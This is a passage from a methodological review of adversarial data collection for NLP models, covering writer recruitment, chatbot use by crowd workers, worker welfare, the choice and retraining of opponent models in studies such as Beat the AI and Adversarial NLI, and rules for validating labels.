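Bartolo and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 Mechanical Turk tasks, had more than 98% of them approved, and then passed an onboarding process. They later removed a worker's examples if validators had judged fewer than 80% of that worker's questions valid. They also checked for repetitive work and inspected some examples by hand. Of the 1,931 people who took part, 1,559 contributed to the final datasets.

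The approval rate is the weakest of these filters, because a worker can keep a near-perfect record without doing careful work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that researchers on Prolific, another recruitment platform, approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions and 99.6% of those written with help from ChatGPT.

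A practice task reveals more if the organiser scores it sensibly. If the organiser counts apparent model errors, the test will favour people who write ambiguous questions or give wrong answers. A test that demands early success may exclude good writers. In sessions where one linguist worked alone, the success rate was zero at first, then rose to 44%, 50% and 61%. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend unscored trials before collection begins and a running list of strategies that have worked. The list should help writers work faster, but it may make their examples more alike.

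After recruitment, an organiser needs to watch how people work as well as whether their answers are right. *Cascading Biases* (2022) found that models trained on examples from the third of annotators who seemed to take the most shortcuts generalised worse than models trained on the same number of examples from randomly chosen annotators. This held for almost every measure used to identify shortcut-taking. The shortcut-takers' questions were also less often valid, and a model could answer more of them by matching words.

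Firms that supply experts to AI companies screen applicants much more heavily, but not obviously better. Mercor, one of these firms, says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an automated interviewer assesses applicants' technical answers, cadence and enunciation. Such an interview could reject someone who writes excellent questions but speaks hesitantly or with an unfamiliar accent.

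### Prolific writers and missing ones

Strict screening often leaves a small group of reliable people, and researchers may be tempted to let them write most of the dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found signs in three language datasets that models can then learn the writers' habits. Models performed better when given the identity of each example's writer, and they could recognise the most productive writers. They often did poorly on examples from people who had written none of the training data.

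One writer's habit can become an annotation artifact. If she makes most of her contradictions by changing a number in the passage, a random split will put that pattern in both the training set and the test set.

Geva and colleagues recommend that no one write for both the training set and the test set. An organiser can reserve all the work of some writers for testing, then compare the model's score with the score from a random split that has the same amount of training data. A much lower score on the reserved writers' work suggests that the model has learned the habits of the writers it was trained on.

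In adversarial collection, the model may also score lower on the reserved writers' examples because those writers were better at fooling models. Repeating the test with different writers reserved would help to rule this out. The organiser could also move a few of the reserved writers' examples into training, and compare the result with adding the same number of other people's examples. If the reserved writers' examples raise the score on their remaining examples more, the writers' habits are the more likely explanation for the drop.

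Holding some writers in reserve can't reveal faults that the whole group overlooks. Bartolo and colleagues required workers to live in Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States to ensure good English. This rule excludes fluent speakers elsewhere and their knowledge of local institutions, idioms and varieties of English. Two of the three linguists in the shared task spoke English as a second language. A language test would admit people like them wherever they live.

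None of these writing studies compared recruits from different countries, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors go unfound under such a rule. The linguists' uneven results across topics suggest that background matters, but 100 questions from three people are weak evidence. An organiser could learn more by recruiting from several places and counting the kinds of error that only one group finds.

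### Writers who use chatbots

Estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots range from 1% to over 80%, partly because researchers have studied different platforms and tasks. Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted work. The study did not cover other chatbots, though about three-quarters of the workers used at least one of these more than once a month.

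Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged respondents who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which was 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. Some Mechanical Turk respondents may also have been working together, since 41% had closely related internet addresses.

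Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a different study, which looked for programs that complete surveys by themselves. The study found little sign of them on most platforms but flagged 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk. Older scripted bots may explain much of that figure. Gordon, the researcher quoted in the article, works for Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk.

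The 1% figure is probably too low for adversarial collection, because Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing for a bonus tends to be both. The workers for Adversarial NLI and the assistants study came from Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, so this evidence casts little doubt on their work. An organiser who recruited there in the same way today could not assume that people had written the examples.

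If validators confirm that an example fooled the model, the error is real even if a chatbot drafted the text. Chatbot use matters more when an organiser claims that the data show human ingenuity or variety. Xu and Malkin found that answers suspected of coming from a chatbot resembled one another more closely than the other answers did. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found the same pattern in summaries written by crowd workers. If many writers use the same chatbot, a test on reserved writers may miss the shared habits, because the chatbot will have influenced both sets of writers.

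Validators can also use chatbots, and they leave less evidence when they do. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the same form as a validator's vote. If a validator copies a chatbot's verdict, a second model replaces the human check, and it may make the same mistakes as the opponent model.

Bans on AI use are hard to enforce. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, but that difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the answers were worthless, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

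Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower, with a median of ten minutes against six. Detection software is no better as grounds for an accusation. International Business Times reports that, under the guidelines on OpenAI projects, reviewers must not use it because it is unreliable.

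An organiser could record keystrokes and pasting, with the workers' consent, and investigate repeated patterns instead of single answers. The organiser could also supply an approved assistant and log its suggestions, so that anyone who uses the data can see how much of each example a person wrote. Xu and Malkin paid all workers, including any they suspected of using AI, which protects honest workers from a mistaken accusation but removes the financial penalty for cheating.

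Better working conditions might also help. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews in which one AI trainer blamed low pay and contracts that end without warning. Another started using a chatbot to check her work because she feared losing her income, then found it easier to put everything through one. A trial registered as *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, due to run until the end of 2026, will test whether pay and performance bonuses change how often survey workers use AI.

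### Writing and reading abuse

Collecting data for hate-speech filters and chat models may require people to write or read abuse for hours. Adversarial collection adds to the strain because writers must invent the abuse, then keep rewording it until the model classifies it as harmless. A bonus gives them a reason to continue when they would rather stop. Validators may repeatedly see the abuse that worked best, though they don't have to invent any.

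The quiz and reading-comprehension studies involved little such material, so their results can't show which protections work. Complaints from the wider industry suggest that organisers should not rely on a contractor to provide these protections. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unpaid training, time pressure and a lack of mental-health protections among their working conditions.

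Sensible precautions include describing the material before people sign up, limiting session length, offering counselling and letting people avoid particular kinds of abuse. Workers also need to be able to skip an item or leave without losing pay or damaging their approval rate. Organisers could ask about distress before and after sessions and follow up with people who quit, since a survey of those who stay would miss anyone who left because they found the work unbearable.

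The method of payment can undo these precautions. Bianet describes a project in which the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. Under this rule, a writer who pauses after a distressing example loses money. An hourly wage that covers breaks, with a modest bonus for verified errors, would make it easier for writers to pause.

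## Choosing the opponent model and updating it between rounds

Writers adapt to the model they are trying to beat, so the choice of opponent affects how long the work takes, what the writers earn and what kind of examples they produce. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured these effects by running the same reading-comprehension task against three models of different strength.

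### Three opponents for one task

The weakest opponent was BiDAF, a neural network from 2017. The other two, BERT and the stronger RoBERTa, were first trained on large amounts of general text. All three were trained to answer questions from SQuAD, whose writers had no model to beat.

As in the later study of assistants, workers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. The opponent model then picked an answer to each question from the passage. If the two answers were close enough, the model won and the worker had to write another question. Workers earned $2 per task, which involved writing up to five questions that beat the model. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each opponent, 10,000 for training and the rest for development and testing.

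They measured closeness with *F1*, which is twice the number of words that two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. "New York" and "New York City" share two words and contain five in total, so their F1 is 4/5, or 80%. Under *exact match*, which is stricter, an answer is right only if it is the same as the reference answer. The model won whenever F1 exceeded 40%, so a worker could not win just because the model had added "City".

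But the rule can also count a correct answer as an error. If the correct answer is one word and the writer highlights that word plus four others, the model's one-word answer scores only 33%. Writers were told to highlight the shortest correct answer, yet their answers averaged 2.9 words against BiDAF and 3.2 against RoBERTa, compared with 2.6 in SQuAD. Some writers may have noticed that longer answers made the model easier to beat.

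| Opponent | F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | Fooling rate (apparent errors) | Mean time per task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 9 min 12 s | $13.05 |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 12 min 2 s | $9.97 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 11 min 26 s | $10.49 |

Assuming every task produced five successful questions, writers spent between 60 and 68 seconds on each attempt, whichever model they faced. Stronger opponents mainly required more attempts. Because the fee per task was fixed, writers earned less per hour against them. To keep pay at $13.05 an hour, the organisers would have had to offer $2.62 a task against BERT and $2.49 against RoBERTa. Tasks took longer against BERT even though RoBERTa was harder to fool, perhaps because the workers differed or had more practice.

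The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question, including training, screening and validation. That is nearly twice the writers' fees, which come to $14,400 at five questions per task.

### Errors that belong to one training run

Training the same model twice on the same data usually produces two slightly different models, because each run starts from random settings and goes through the training examples in a random order. A number called the *random seed* controls both. Bartolo and colleagues wanted to know whether their writers had found weaknesses of a model such as BERT in general, or only of the copy they played against.

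The researchers trained ten new copies of each opponent with different seeds and tested them on the 1,000 development questions that people had written against the original. The original scored zero on these questions because they had kept only the ones it got wrong. The new copies' average exact-match scores were 10.7% for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa.

Those figures are more substantial when compared with human performance. A validator chosen at random matched the writer's answer exactly on only 59.2% of the questions written against BERT, so a new copy of BERT got a third as many right as a person did. For BiDAF the proportion was about a sixth. A good part of what the writers collected therefore came from chance mistakes of one particular copy rather than lasting ones, as one would expect when people keep rewording a question until that copy fails.

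The check also provides a baseline for later claims of progress. Suppose a team changes BERT's design and its score on these questions rises from zero to 20%. The new design may not have helped, because retraining the old one would have raised the score just as much. Organisers can run this check after collection without paying writers again. They can also record how many copies fail on each question, since the questions that every copy gets wrong are the best evidence of a lasting weakness.

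### What a weak opponent can still teach

Opponent models go out of date quickly. To test whether questions written against an old model are still useful for training a newer one, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. They then repeated the training with all 87,599 SQuAD training questions added. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. "Hard" means test questions that people wrote against RoBERTa, and "ordinary" means SQuAD test questions.

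| RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary | Hard | Ordinary, SQuAD added | Hard, SQuAD added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 22.1 | 86.3 | 26.7 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 86.7 | 42.4 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 86.7 | 43.7 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 86.5 | 45.9 |

(The right-hand columns of the first row show RoBERTa trained on the full SQuAD set alone.)

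Training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the hard questions from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions written against RoBERTa raised it to 41.0, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Writing against BiDAF, a much weaker model, had therefore produced questions with difficulties that RoBERTa shared.

Training only on adversarial questions lowered both RoBERTa's and BERT's scores on ordinary ones, and the loss grew with the strength of the opponent. Scores on Natural Questions, which was also collected without an opponent, fell as the opponent got stronger too. But both models did slightly better there after training on questions written against BiDAF than after training on SQuAD. Stronger opponents may cause larger losses because writers have to move further from ordinary questions to beat them. Bartolo and colleagues point out that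 SQuAD can be seen as the extreme case of their method, with an opponent so weak that it gets every question wrong and every question is accepted.

The loss disappeared when the researchers added the SQuAD questions. These outnumbered the adversarial ones by almost nine to one, so the result does not show how few ordinary questions would have been enough. Adding SQuAD also made the questions written against RoBERTa the most useful for the hard test, with a score 3.5 points higher than for those written against BiDAF. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had been learning peculiarities of the questions written against it, and that the ordinary questions counteracted this. An organiser would have to weigh the 3.5-point gain against the writers' time, since a task against RoBERTa took 24% longer than one against BiDAF.

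The model trained on the questions also has to be capable enough to learn from them. BiDAF learned almost nothing useful from any of the adversarial sets. Its F1 on ordinary questions was 20.9 after training on the questions written against it, compared with 54.3 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions.

Questions written against a weak opponent stop being useful as a test sooner than as training data. RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, scored 74.1 on test questions written against the weaker BiDAF, close to people's 78.5. On questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 52.7, compared with 73.7 for people. Anyone building a test to last will want the strongest opponent that writers can still beat at a tolerable rate. Bartolo and colleagues expect the method to help most on tasks where models already outscore people on the ordinary test. Where models still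 do badly, they will fail on almost any question, so the collected questions will resemble ordinary data.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Beat the AI kept each opponent model fixed while people wrote questions against it. Adversarial NLI replaced the opponent after each round with one trained on the examples collected so far.

In the first round, writers faced a single BERT model trained on two ordinary NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They worked from short Wikipedia passages and had five tries at each.

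For the second round, the researchers switched to RoBERTa. They added the first round's examples to its training data, along with FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence. They trained several copies with different seeds, and the interface picked one at random for each try so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages were new but still came from Wikipedia, and writers now had ten tries.

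In the third round, writers faced RoBERTa models that had also been trained on the second round's examples. About a sixth of the passages came from Wikipedia, and the rest included news, fiction, how-to instructions, and transcripts of court hearings and presidential debates. Payments rose as the rounds got harder, whereas Beat the AI paid a fixed $2.

| Round | Examples | Fooling rate (apparent) | Fooling rate (verified) | Tries, mean (median) | Seconds per verified error, mean (median) |
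|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| 2 | 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| 3 | 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 20,000 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the models became more robust and the rounds more difficult. They say that both tries and time per verified error rose in later rounds. Both did rise from the first round to the second, with the mean time up 78%. But the mean time fell from the second round to the third, even on Wikipedia passages, where writers needed more tries. They spent about 46 seconds on each try, down from 56, perhaps because they had practised. Time per error therefore depends on the writers' speed as well as the opponent's strength.

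### When a falling fooling rate means progress

Kiela and colleagues propose the error rate against human writers as a concrete measure of how good a model is. Nie and colleagues add the condition that the writers' ability and the difficulty of the passages stay the same.

In the third round, the overall verified rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 8.6%, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The rate on the other kinds of passage must have been about 9%. Those passages supplied most of the examples, so they raised the overall rate and made the retrained opponent look worse. The Wikipedia comparison is fairer, although Nie and colleagues could not rule out that the writers had changed too.

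The drop from 18.3% to 8.1% between the first two rounds is harder to interpret because so much changed at once. The switch to RoBERTa alone made a large difference. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI, the same data as the first opponent, got 47.6% of the first round's test examples right, though BERT had failed on all of them. As in the retraining check, any new model would probably do better on examples chosen because another model failed, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

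The limit on tries also affects the fooling rate, because every failed try stayed in the dataset as a training example and counted in the rate. Suppose that writers have a 40% chance per try on half of the passages and no chance on the other half. With five tries allowed, they would make an average of 2.3 tries on a promising passage and five on a hopeless one, and about 12.6% of all their tries would succeed. With ten tries allowed, they would make ten on each hopeless passage, and the rate would fall to about 8.0%, even with the same opponent, writers and passages. The median number of tries is less sensitive to the limit. It doubled from two to four, which a higher limit alone would not explain, so the second opponent was probably harder to beat, though the fooling rates do not show how much harder.

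Writers are the hardest factor to keep constant. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected NLI examples against a static and a dynamic opponent in parallel for twenty rounds, using the same ten passages throughout. The fooling rate fell for the dynamic opponent and stayed roughly level for the static one. The static opponent's rate still varied between rounds, which the researchers attribute to differences between writers.

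A parallel group like this is the best way to tell whether the opponent has improved. An organiser who cannot afford a full one can keep the old opponent running and assign it at random to a fraction of the new round's tasks. Suppose first-round writers fooled the old model on 15% of tries, and second-round writers fool the new model on 12% and the old model on 20%. Comparing the two models within the second round shows an improvement of 8 percentage points. Comparing across rounds shows only 3, because the second round's writers were better. The two groups need the same passages, pay, number of tries and validation rules.

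### Static or dynamic

A static opponent suits anyone who wants to find the faults of a particular system, such as a filter that a company is about to release. It also suits experiments on other parts of the method, such as a comparison of two ways of paying writers, because changing the opponent halfway through would add another possible cause of any difference.

A trick that fools a static opponent keeps working, so writers paid for each success have an incentive to repeat it, as in Beat the Machine. Retraining can remove that incentive if the opponent has learned from the examples, which the organiser should test before the next round. Ipeirotis's proposal to pay more for unexpected errors addresses the same problem without changing the model.

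With retraining, each round has to wait for validators, and writers need higher pay as successes become rarer. The delay can be short, though. Wallace and colleagues collected 550 examples per round from each group in about a day. Small rounds also give writers less time to repeat a trick before the opponent changes.

There may also be a limit to what repeated retraining can achieve. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised collection in which all labels are correct, builders can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the data they have, and writers find all of that model's errors. The builders train the next model on an equal mixture of the original data and each earlier model's errors. The final system takes a majority vote of all the models.

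The vote of three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If the original data represent the cases of interest, the first model fails on at most a fraction ε of them. These failures make up half of the second model's training data. Even if all of the second model's errors were in that half, it would fail on at most 2ε of the cases there, so the first two models fail together on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third, so the vote fails on at most 11ε² of all cases. An error rate of 1% therefore falls to 0.11% or less, while one of 5% is only guaranteed to fall to 2.75% or less.

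Further rounds may not help, because each earlier set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture. Once the mixture has twenty equal parts, a model with a 5% error rate could get every example from one round wrong and still meet the builders' standard. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the vote's error stays at or above ε²/8, however many rounds the organisers run and however they weight the mixture.

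The worst case may not be typical, so the researchers also simulated the process with a set of images and with SNLI. In both, the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. The simulations used small models and no human writers, so they are weak evidence about real data collection, but they are still a good reason to keep some test examples from every past round and check each new opponent on all of them. If an opponent starts to fail on old examples, collecting another round may not be the best use of the money.

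Wrong labels make the problem worse because no model can reliably predict a random label, so mislabelled cases keep turning up as errors and going back into the training data. Shirali and colleagues show that these cases can come to make up a substantial share of that data. Organisers should therefore finish validating each round before retraining on it.

### One opponent or several

Several copies of a model can share the role of opponent. Nie and colleagues picked one copy at random for each attempt, which made it hard for writers to learn the quirks of any single copy. But an example counted as a success if it fooled the chosen copy, even if it would not have fooled the others.

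Their results suggest that this happened fairly often. The RoBERTa opponents got 19.3% of their own round's test examples right in the second round and 20.4% in the third, below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the weaknesses were common to RoBERTa models. But about a fifth of the examples did not reliably fool them, which is close to the figure for BERT in the Beat the AI retraining check.

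A random draw also lets writers fool the model by resubmitting the same sentence. If one copy in five fails on a sentence, a writer who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of drawing that copy at least once. The interface should reject repeated submissions, including ones with trivial changes.

Organisers can instead require every copy to fail. If writers fool one copy on 10% of tries, and a second copy gets a fifth of those examples right, the fooling rate against both is 8%. This small drop removes many chance errors, though the drop grows with each copy added. Extra copies also make the interface slower and more expensive to run, unless the organisers use them only to check the finished examples.

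Using more copies of one design will not expose the weaknesses they all share. Even after training on all the Beat the AI data, RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions written against BERT (65.1 to 62.2 F1), while BERT did slightly better on those written against RoBERTa (54.2 to 52.7). Adversarial NLI shows a larger gap. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on the third round's test and RoBERTa 20.4%, though RoBERTa was better on ordinary tests. BERT scored higher because the examples were written to fool RoBERTa, not because it had mastered them, as its score was no better than guessing.

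Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs for the fourth round of NLI on Dynabench, to keep the examples from fitting one model too closely. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar across 30 languages, also selected examples against more than one model. Professional linguists wrote sentences that depend on grammar absent from English, checked them, and kept the ones on which leading models did worst. The team then tested more than 50 models. Most were close to chance at spotting grammatical errors, and the best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the difficulty was clearly not specific to one model. It is uncertain how much the selection contributed, because linguists looking for difficult grammar might have written equally hard sentences without it.

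For most projects, a reasonable compromise is to let writers play against one model, then run the finished examples through several others and record which models fail on each. The organisers can keep all the valid examples for training and give priority in a test set to those that models of different designs fail on. If the opponent is a company's hosted model, they should also record its version and settings for every attempt, because an update halfway through would accidentally turn a static opponent into a dynamic one.

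## Separating model errors from labelling errors

An example may fool every model it is tested on only because the writer chose the wrong label. Mislabelled examples make up a larger share of apparent model errors than of all submissions, and their share of apparent errors grows as the model improves.

### Why bad labels collect among the apparent errors

In a hypothetical task with two labels, writers mislabel a fraction *e* of their examples and the model gets a fraction *m* wrong. We assume the two kinds of mistake are independent, so the model errs equally often whether or not the writer's label is right.

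The writer is wrong and the model right on a fraction *e*(1 − *m*) of the examples. The writer is right and the model wrong on (1 − *e*)*m*. When both are wrong they give the same label, since there is only one wrong label to give, and no error appears. The mislabelled share of the apparent errors is therefore

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*m*]

With 10,000 examples and a writer error rate of 5%, the formula gives these results.

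| Model's error rate | Writer wrong, model right | Writer right, model wrong | Mislabelled share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The writers are equally careful in every row. The share of labelling errors rises because a better model leaves fewer real errors to find. The model's error rate here is measured on examples that people wrote to fool it, so it is usually much higher than its rate on an ordinary test.

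The writer's and the model's errors are unlikely to be exactly independent. A confusing passage may lead both to the same wrong label. If both were wrong on 3% of the examples in the first row, instead of the 1% that independence implies, the mislabelled share would fall from 17% to 11%. Writers who mislabel on purpose to collect a bonus raise that share. In a task with three labels, the writer and the model can also choose different wrong labels, which raises it slightly.

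The same arithmetic explains why organisers can often skip checking the examples that the model got right. If the writer and the model each have a 5% error rate, they agree on 9,050 of 10,000 examples, and only 25 of those have a wrong label. Nie and colleagues put such examples into their training set unchecked. This is riskier when the model was trained on labels from similar workers, since it may have learned their mistakes.

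Selecting examples that are hard for a model can increase the share of disputed labels, even when nobody wrote the examples to fool it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to filter easy examples out of four existing datasets. The original annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the examples that remained. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with one of the strongest models. Some of the remaining examples may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but the scores don't show which are which.

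### What the validators of Adversarial NLI rejected

In the first round of Adversarial NLI, validators confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors, so the fooling rate fell from 29.68% to 18.33% after checking. They confirmed only 49% in the second and third rounds.

The pattern fits the formula. Rejected examples fell from 11.4% of all examples in the first round to about 8.5% in the second and 8.9% in the third, while verified errors fell by more than half. If every rejection were a plain mistake by the writer, the writers' error rate under the two-label formula would be about 14% in the first round, 9% in the second and 10% in the third.

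The true rates were probably lower, because the rejections also include ambiguous examples. Nie and colleagues treated ambiguous examples differently from writers' labelling errors. If two validators agreed on a label other than the writer's, their label replaced it and the example went into the training set. An example was discarded only when the validators could not agree on any label.

A linguist examined 500 verified examples from each round and judged 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. In one example, the passage says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the writer's statement says that he gave "some" of it. The statement was labelled "contradiction", and both validators agreed with that label. The model chose "entailment", which the dataset records as a verified error. The model's answer is defensible, though. In ordinary conversation "some" suggests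 "not all", but in logic anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it.

Nie and colleagues also report that validators agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI and MNLI. Those figures can only cover examples that had already passed validation. At most one in three votes on a rejected example matched the writer's label, so with 38% of the apparent errors rejected, agreement across all of them could not have exceeded about 75%. Organisers who report agreement should calculate it before they remove any examples.

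### Strict and lenient checks

Adversarial NLI required two validators to agree with the writer's label and used a third to break ties. In their twenty-round NLI study, Wallace and colleagues asked three validators to label each example without seeing the writer's label. If the three disagreed, two more voted, and the example stayed only if four of the five chose the same label. They also removed examples reported more than once as spam or badly garbled. For Beat the AI, Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three validators gave an answer that matched the writer's.

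The table compares these rules on a two-label task, treating a pass as agreement with the writer. It assumes that validators vote independently and are right 90% of the time on clear examples and 70% on hard ones.

| Rule | Clear, right label: kept | Clear, wrong label: kept | Hard, right label: kept | Hard, wrong label: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes, with a tie-break | 97.2% | 2.8% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
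| Three in agreement, or four of five | 92.6% | 0.1% | 55.9% | 4.4% |
| One of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 97.3% | 65.7% |

The strictest rule removes nearly all the wrong labels, but it also discards 44% of the hard examples with correct labels, which are often what the organiser was paying for. It also takes about 3.5 votes per clear example, compared with 2.2 for the tie-break rule.

The more accurate the model, the stricter the checking rule needs to be. Suppose writers mislabel 5% of clear examples. If the model errs on 20% of them, the tie-break rule leaves 0.6% wrong labels among the verified errors. If the model errs on only 1%, the tie-break rule leaves 13% and the strict rule leaves 0.7%. A team that keeps the same rule while the model improves will therefore collect a larger share of wrong labels each round.

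The lenient rule would be almost useless on a two-label task, since three validators guessing at random would pass 87.5% of examples. It makes more sense for reading comprehension, where an answer can be any stretch of the passage and two people rarely choose the same wrong one by chance. Among the test and development questions, 87.95% of those written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85.41% for BERT and 82.63% for RoBERTa.

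Those figures may have fallen because writers facing a stronger opponent made more mistakes, or because they wrote harder questions. Bartolo and colleagues accept that the check discarded some valid questions. They wanted to compare the three opponents fairly, and keeping only questions that somebody could answer serves that purpose. But removing unanswered questions also raises the human scores on the finished test.

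The researchers did not run this check on the 30,000 training questions. If those resembled the questions that were checked, validators would have failed to reproduce the answers to about one in six of those written against RoBERTa. Instead, the researchers relied mainly on checking the writers. They reviewed a sample of each worker's tasks by hand, 6 for someone who had completed 10 and 16 for someone who had completed 1,000, and discarded all the work of anyone whose success rate fell below 80%. They also dropped workers when validators could answer fewer than half of their questions. Such reviews take little effort and catch careless writers, but they miss the occasional mistakes of good ones.

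Wallace and colleagues applied the same strict rule to three groups of 11,000 examples, which allows a comparison with ordinary collection. The rule removed 30% of the examples written without a model (leaving 7,684), 35% of those written against a static model (leaving 7,102) and 37% of those written against a dynamic one (leaving 6,911). Adversarial writing therefore made the labels somewhat less reliable, but most of the loss would have happened without it.

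Much of it probably came from unclear writing. The researchers and colleagues in their field also wrote 1,000 test examples about the same passages. They collected 15 crowd labels for each and removed the 21 examples on which nine or fewer people chose the intended label. New crowd workers then got 93.2% of the remaining labels right. If validators of that accuracy had voted independently under the strict rule, they would have rejected fewer than 4% of these examples. Collecting new labels after filtering was good practice, because the votes used to select the examples would overstate people's accuracy on them.

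### When readers legitimately disagree

The formula assumes that each example has one right label. In SNLI and MNLI, five people labelled some of the examples, and *Embracing Ambiguity* (2021) notes that researchers commonly filter out those with no majority label. The rest receive a single label, so a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous vote. For an example with a three-to-two split, a model that gives 60% probability to the majority label and 40% to the other might reflect people's judgments better than one that gives 99% to the majority label.

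Annotators disagree much more on some tasks than on others. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.88 for recognising objects in small photographs and 0.72 for labelling abuse aimed at chatbots, but only 0.20 for judging whether a chatbot's conversation was safe. On that last task, a label decided by three annotators' votes depends heavily on which annotators vote.

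A majority vote can also remove one group's view almost completely. Suppose that 30% of readers find a remark offensive because they recognise an insult aimed at people like them, and the other 70% see nothing wrong with it. A writer from the smaller group submits it as offensive, and the model labels it benign. If validators are drawn at random, the chance that they confirm the model's error is 21.6% under the tie-break rule and 4.4% under the strict one, the same as for a hard example with a wrong label in the table. The organiser would usually conclude that the writer had made a mistake. More votes from the same pool would make this outcome more likely.

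It would help to recruit validators who know the insult and to ask them a narrower question. Validators disagree less about whether a remark breaks a written rule, such as a ban on comparing an ethnic group to animals, than about whether it is offensive. Somebody still has to choose the rule, but others can inspect that choice. If the purpose is to learn how different people react, the organiser should keep every vote and any background information the validators agree to share.

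Asking annotators to explain their labels can help separate mistakes from defensible readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes VariErr NLI, in which four annotators labelled each of 500 examples and explained their choices in writing. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations under blinded conditions. An annotator who rejects her own earlier reasoning probably made a mistake. If her colleagues accept her reasoning even though they chose another label, the example probably supports both readings. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can generate and validate the explanations instead.

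This is too expensive for a large dataset, but organisers could use it on the examples where validators disagree. Adversarial NLI's writers had already explained their successful examples, so the extra work would be to show those explanations to a second group after its members had voted without seeing them. Validators who saw the explanations before voting could be persuaded to accept a bad label.

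### A language model as validator

Replacing human validators with a language model would save a lot of money, and Omar and colleagues offer a test of whether it is justified. Their program draws three human labels for each example and measures the agreement. It then swaps one of the three for the model's label, measures again, and repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the data. The model passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.72, disagreement is 0.28, so the swap may lower agreement by up to 0.028.

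*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed an earlier method that compares the model with each human annotator and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. This method requires the same people to label every example, which crowd validators rarely do.

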